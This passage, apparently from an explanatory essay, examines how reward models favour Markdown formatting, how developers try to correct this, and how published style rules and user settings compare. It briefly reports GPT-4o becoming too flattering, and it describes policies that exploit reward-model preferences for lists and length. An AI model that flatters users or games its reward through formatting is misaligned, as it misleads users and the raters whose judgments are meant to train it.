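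The two-headed model might do better, because its penalty applies to whole answers and so acts on this indirect advantage too. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy on it. They used it to rank eight existing models by their answers to AlpacaEval prompts. Compared with the ranking from a standard reward model, all four Llama models fell by one to three places, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. We would expect these changes if the Llama models had gained most from formatting, but the ranking doesn't show what a policy would learn from the corrected scores.

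The researchers suspect that their reward model, which is based on Llama, also favours answers from other Llama models. This may be why an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still finished above a version of GPT-4 in the ranking.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only reward models. Li and colleagues report better benchmark results for policies trained with their information-theoretic method, but benchmark scores don't show how much Markdown the answers contain. The inference-time study comes closer to showing this by giving example answers from DPO policies, but counting the Markdown in answers to several hundred prompts would be more convincing.

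In the fullest test of trained policies, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two small chat models, once with the original RM-Mistral-7B reward model and once with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the models' answers to 100 new prompts. Training with the original reward model lengthened Qwen3-4B's average answer from 274 words to 331 and raised the share of answers judged unnecessarily wordy from 53% to 74%. With the edited version, the average answer was 285 words and 58% were judged unnecessarily wordy. Llama-3.2-3B's average answer went from 301 words to 318 with the original and to 291 with the edited version. The judge rated the quality of Qwen's answers slightly higher with the edited version than with the original, and the quality of Llama's about the same with both.

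The correction made trained chatbots less wordy, which testing the reward model alone could not have shown. But the judge rated quality, wordiness, flattery and unsupported confidence, and the study has no count of headers, lists, bold text or emojis. Shorter answers usually contain less Markdown, so formatting probably fell as well. It could also have become denser, as it did when Ferrara and colleagues penalized length and the share of answers with Markdown rose. Liu and colleagues could settle this with little work by counting the Markdown in the answers they already have.

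A reward model's overall win rate can't replace such a count. Suppose a corrected model gives lists a bonus of 1 on half of all prompts and a penalty of 1 on the other half. Its win rate on edited pairs would be 50%, but at β = 0.1 the ideal policy would use a list in almost every answer to the first half and almost none to the second. This would be desirable if the first half were requests for recipes and the second half requests for letters. If the halves were arbitrary, the chatbot would be worse than before, but the win rate would still be 50%.

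### Would the corrections keep a useful list?

No published result shows whether a corrected reward model distinguishes between questions that call for a list and questions that don't. Zhang and colleagues give only one win rate for each format. Their 53% for lists could come from a model that favours lists where they are useful, or from one that scores them the same way whatever the question. Calculating the win rate separately for edited pairs where the user's question called for a list and pairs where it didn't would show which is the case.

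There is little reason to expect these methods to teach a reward model when formatting is appropriate. The correlation penalty treats a bullet in a packing list the same as a bullet in a letter of condolence, and so does the mutual information penalty unless the developer measures mutual information separately for different kinds of prompt. The counterexamples train the reward model to prefer less structured responses, and none of the added pairs show when structure is better.

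BiasReducer adapts to each set of answers, but it chooses edits by how much an attribute influences the scores, regardless of whether that influence is justified. On a collection of recipes, for example, a good reward model's scores should depend quite strongly on whether the steps are in a numbered list. BiasReducer would therefore rank formatting highly and weaken the preference, within the limit set by its accuracy test on ordinary pairs.

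To learn when people prefer a list to prose, a reward model needs labels that show it, such as people's choices between prose and list versions of the same answer, collected for many kinds of prompt. The 100 structure pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues had people judge are a small start. They all answer short, single-sentence questions, and people preferred the structured version so often that the set has few examples where they preferred prose.

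## Data cleaning, written style rules and user settings

A developer can also reduce formatting without correcting the reward model. It can change what the language model learns by cleaning the example answers used in training, or by asking raters more specific questions when they label preference pairs. Or it can give the finished chatbot written style rules and let users adjust them, which takes much less work but leaves the learned habit in place.

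### Cleaning the example answers

The data for the early rounds of Llama 3's post-training (the training that follows pretraining) often contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, according to Meta's 2024 technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta wrote rules that deleted or changed such examples. For overused apologies such as "I'm sorry", it instead balanced the share of examples that contained them. Balancing would suit lists better than deletion, because a chatbot still needs to learn to use lists where they help, as in recipes.

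Data cleaning matters most when models write the training examples, as they did for most of Llama 3's post-training data. If a model overuses emojis, the next version learns from answers that contain too many of them. OpenAI tried to break a similar loop in 2026 by filtering mentions of goblins and other creatures out of its training data.

Meta didn't report how often Llama 3 used emojis before and after the cleaning, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The benefit may shrink if a reward model later favours the same format. In the earlier drift-penalty example, a small bonus for lists raised a model's list rate from 30% to 76%. If cleaning had first cut the rate to 5%, the same training would raise it to 28%, almost where the uncleaned model started. Two more rounds, each using the newest policy as the reference, would raise the cleaned model's rate to 74% and then to more than 95%.

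Cleaning emojis out of one model's training data doesn't guarantee that later models will use few of them. Less than a year after releasing Llama 3, Meta entered the emoji-heavy version of Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena. Meta hasn't said publicly whether it had stopped removing emojis from its data or a later stage of training brought them back.

### Asking raters for separate scores

Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback may show less format bias because GPT-4 rated four qualities separately, including truthfulness and helpfulness. The average of the four scores decided the winner. A judge that has to score truthfulness should be checking the claims, so bold text is less likely to sway it than a judge that only has to name the better answer.

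Suppose one answer gives a false date in bullets and another gives the right date in plain prose. The bullets might add 1 point to the first answer's helpfulness score and nothing to its other scores, which raises its average by 0.25. The false date might take 2 points off its truthfulness score and 1 off its helpfulness score, which lowers its average by 0.75, so the prose answer ends up with the higher average.

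But the method depends on the judge scoring each of the four questions independently. If the tidy bullets make the whole answer seem more careful, they could add a point to every score. The average then rises by 1 and the wrong answer wins. Averaging doesn't remove this spillover, which psychologists call a halo effect.

Zhang and colleagues did not test their suggestion. UltraFeedback also differs from the other collections they counted in its prompts and answers, and either difference could explain the weaker bias. To test the suggestion, researchers could have the same judge label the same pairs twice, once with a single verdict and once with four scores, and train a reward model on each set of labels.

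Two other results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate scores are not enough. A reward model trained on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs still strongly favoured bold text, and so did ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately. Asking specific questions also can't solve another problem they raise, that a small group of raters stands in for everyone who will use the model.

A developer could add a fifth question, about presentation. Raters could then record separately that they liked the bullets, and the developer could decide how much that score should count for a recipe or a letter. This is close to what the two-headed reward model is trained to learn without such labels.

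### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's system prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, both publish guidance on how their chatbots should format answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published on 25 March 2026, describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI uses the spec to tell readers what it wants from its models, whereas Anthropic's system prompts are the instructions that Claude receives.

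The May 2024 Model Spec made Markdown the default in conversation. In the copy that DaoCloud (2024) reposted, OpenAI describes an "interactive" setting, which is on unless a developer turns it off. When it is on, the assistant uses Markdown and a chatty style with clarifying questions. When it is off, the assistant uses minimal formatting and adds nothing the developer didn't ask for. Minimal formatting is sensible when another program will read the answer, since stray asterisks could cause errors. But the setting depends on whether the exchange is a conversation, so a condolence letter and a packing list would have the same default.

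A later version of the Model Spec has a section called "Use appropriate style". OpenAI summarizes it as default guidance on formatting and delivery, aimed at clarity and usability. The summary mentions "neat bullet points", short pieces of code and voice conversations as forms an answer might take, and it doesn't favour prose over these.

Anthropic made prose the default in its instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April and included in *System Prompts* (2026). Claude was to answer ordinary questions in sentences and paragraphs, and to write reports, technical documents and explanations without bullets or numbered lists unless the user asked for them. It was also never to use bullets when declining a request, because the extra care of writing prose could "soften the blow".

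Anthropic loosened these rules within a few months. The table compares the formatting sections of its prompts for three models. The prompts for the later models come from Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Lists | Headers and bold text | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | Only if the user asks or they are essential | As little as clarity allows | Only if the user asks or has just used one |
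| 24 July | Opus 5 | If the user asks or they help with clarity | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | If the user asks or they help with clarity, but never in refusals or personal chats | As little as clarity requires, and none in personal chats | No specific rule |
| 30 October and 9 November | Opus 5 | Same as in July | No specific rule | No specific rule |

By November Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and their prompts may differ from these.

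The change from "essential" to "help with clarity" matters in practice because many lists help but few are essential. A writer can nearly always put the same items in a paragraph. A user who asks how three phone contracts differ could expect a list from Opus 5. Anthropic's April rules were less clear about such a case, because one paragraph banned lists in explanations and another allowed them for complicated material.

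However, the older rules were easier to check. A short program could find most violations of the April emoji rule by looking for emojis in Claude's answer and in the user's previous message. Deciding whether a list "helps" takes judgement. A reader or AI judge who favours lists will tend to decide that it does, so the same format bias could affect both the chatbot and the check on it.

Fable 5.1's prompt is the only one of the three in which Anthropic explains when formatting is wrong for the social situation. Anthropic's reason is that any formatting makes a conversation feel more formal and professional, which may not suit a friendly or emotional exchange. This gives Claude some basis for deciding whether to use formatting in cases that Anthropic didn't list, such as a note to a neighbour about a lost cat.

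### Can a rule against bullets make the prose worse?

Willison (2025) suggests in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that a system prompt can be read as a list of things the model used to do before someone told it to stop. An older edition of Anthropic's *System Prompts* bans lists in reports and explanations in almost the same words as the April 2026 version, so by this reading Anthropic had trouble with bulleted reports for a long time. If training had removed the habit, Anthropic would have had less reason to keep the ban.

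Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers that squeeze short, curt points into dense paragraphs, and blames this partly on a prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. Breunig compares the list rules for Fable 5, released in June 2026, with those for Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 rules were a shorter version of the strict April ones.

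A model could easily follow a rule against bullet points and still write a list. Asked whether to take the train or fly, it might write, "Train: slower, cheaper, more legroom. Plane: faster, pricier, bag fees." This is harder to read than either a bulleted list or two full sentences.

The explanation fits Fable 5 better than Opus 5, because Anthropic's July prompt for Opus 5 doesn't discourage bullets. If Opus 5 writes in the same cramped way, as Breunig believes, something else must be causing it. The cause could be training, or the prompt's request for "focused, brief, and concise" answers, which a model could meet by leaving out the words that connect one point to the next.

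Anthropic seems to have noticed something similar. On 30 October it added a paragraph to the Opus 5 prompt asking for plain writing, with short, direct sentences rather than "compressed or clever phrasing", but left the sentence about lists unchanged. This suggests that Anthropic saw compression as a separate fault from the number of bullets, though it published no explanation or measurements.

A researcher could separate these causes by sending Fable 5 the same questions with the strict rule, with the looser one and with neither. The test could be run through the Claude API, the service through which other companies' programs use the model, because Anthropic's prompts don't apply there. Counting bullets would show whether each rule worked, and asking people to rate the paragraphs would show whether it made the prose worse.

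### How well do models follow the rules?

Neither Anthropic's published prompts nor OpenAI's announcements of less formatting include figures on how often the models comply. Comparing these documents therefore shows what each company asked for, which may be quite different from what users get.

Models may also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. Anthropic can add a long-conversation reminder to the end of a user's message, which, according to the April prompt, is there to help Claude "remember its instructions over long conversations". This suggests that Claude doesn't always follow its instructions equally well. But the reminder covers instructions in general, so it isn't evidence that the formatting rules in particular lose their effect.

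A written rule against bullet lists could plausibly weaken over a long conversation, because a chatbot continues the text in front of it, including its own earlier answers. If Claude uses bullets once when a user asks for a shopping list, the next answer follows an example with bullets in it. After ten such answers, the conversation contains far more bulleted text than text about avoiding bullets. Researchers could test this by asking the same question at the start of a conversation, after ten messages and after fifty, and by varying whether the earlier answers contained lists.

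A model can also follow a rule too closely. Breunig points to another change between the Fable prompts, in the web search instructions. Anthropic told Fable 5 to use one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research, but told Fable 5.1 to use as many as it needed and no more. Breunig guesses that Claude had been taking the numbers too literally, and notes that Anthropic advises its customers to simplify or delete instructions they wrote for older models.

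The same could happen with formatting rules. A company might write a very strict ban because its current model keeps reverting to bullets, and the ban might produce a reasonable balance. Under the same ban, a model that follows instructions more closely may avoid lists even for the steps of changing a tyre. Anthropic may also have loosened its rules in July and September because it had trained the newer models to use fewer bullets, or because those models needed less forceful instructions.

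### Letting users choose

OpenAI added formatting controls to ChatGPT's personalization settings in December 2025. One lets users choose more emojis, fewer emojis or the default amount. Another offers the same choices for headers and lists together, so a person who likes headers in long answers but dislikes bullets has to write a custom instruction.

Claude has a looser equivalent. In its prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells Claude that people can describe their tastes in tone and formatting under "user preferences" and can change its writing through a "style" feature. A written preference can be more precise than a three-way control, since someone could ask for numbered steps in recipes and plain paragraphs everywhere else. But this only helps people who know what they want and bother to write it down.

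Caoui's estimates suggest that users are almost evenly split on emojis, so a single reward model for everyone can't give both groups what they like. A setting can, and it saves the company from having to guess a new user's preference from a short message.

A user setting for lists is imprecise, because whether people want a list depends on the question as well as on their taste. Someone who chooses fewer lists after seeing bullets in casual conversation may still want one when packing for a holiday. An instruction to use *fewer* lists leaves the model some room to judge when one is wanted, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the model is complying.

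The choices could also help researchers, because a user who asks for fewer emojis has expressed a view about emojis alone, whereas someone who votes for a formatted answer may be voting for its content. If OpenAI published how many people choose "more" and how many choose "less", the figures would be some of the clearest evidence yet about taste in formatting. They would still leave out everyone who never opens the settings, and people annoyed by emojis probably have more reason to look for the control than people who mildly enjoy them.

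### Suppressing the habit or removing it

A written rule or user setting suppresses formatting without changing the model's weights, so the model still tends to format its answers when the instruction is absent. Removing that tendency requires changing the weights through new training.

Suppression has practical advantages. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI could change the system prompt before starting to return users to the older model. A company can test a new rule and withdraw it the same day. It can also give different users different instructions, as with the emoji setting.

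The weakness of written formatting instructions is that they work only when they are in the prompt. Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to the API, so a company that builds a customer-service bot on Claude gets no formatting rules unless it writes its own. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, its tool for office work. Users of those products can't look up which formatting rules apply.

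Formatting habits that a style rule suppresses can also re-enter the training data. If a developer collects a model's answers without the rule in place and trains the next model on them, that model will learn the suppressed formatting. Cleaning the data would remove some of it, but only the formats that someone had thought to look for.

Developers could also use a rule to help remove the habit. They could tell a model to write in prose where prose is enough, collect the answers, and train the model on them without the instruction, so that it learns to write that way by default. As with Llama 3's cleaned data, though, later training with a reward model that scores lists higher could undo much of this, so the order of the steps would matter.

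Removing most lists from the training data may leave a model that writes poor ones when a user asks for them, and a company can't reverse the change with a new sentence in the prompt. Most users would probably want a model that writes prose by default and still produces a good table on request. A developer could check for this by counting the Markdown in a model's answers to the same questions with no instruction, with a rule against formatting and with a request for it. If training had removed the formatting habit, the count would be low even with no instruction, but if the company was only suppressing it, the count would be high without the rule and low with it.
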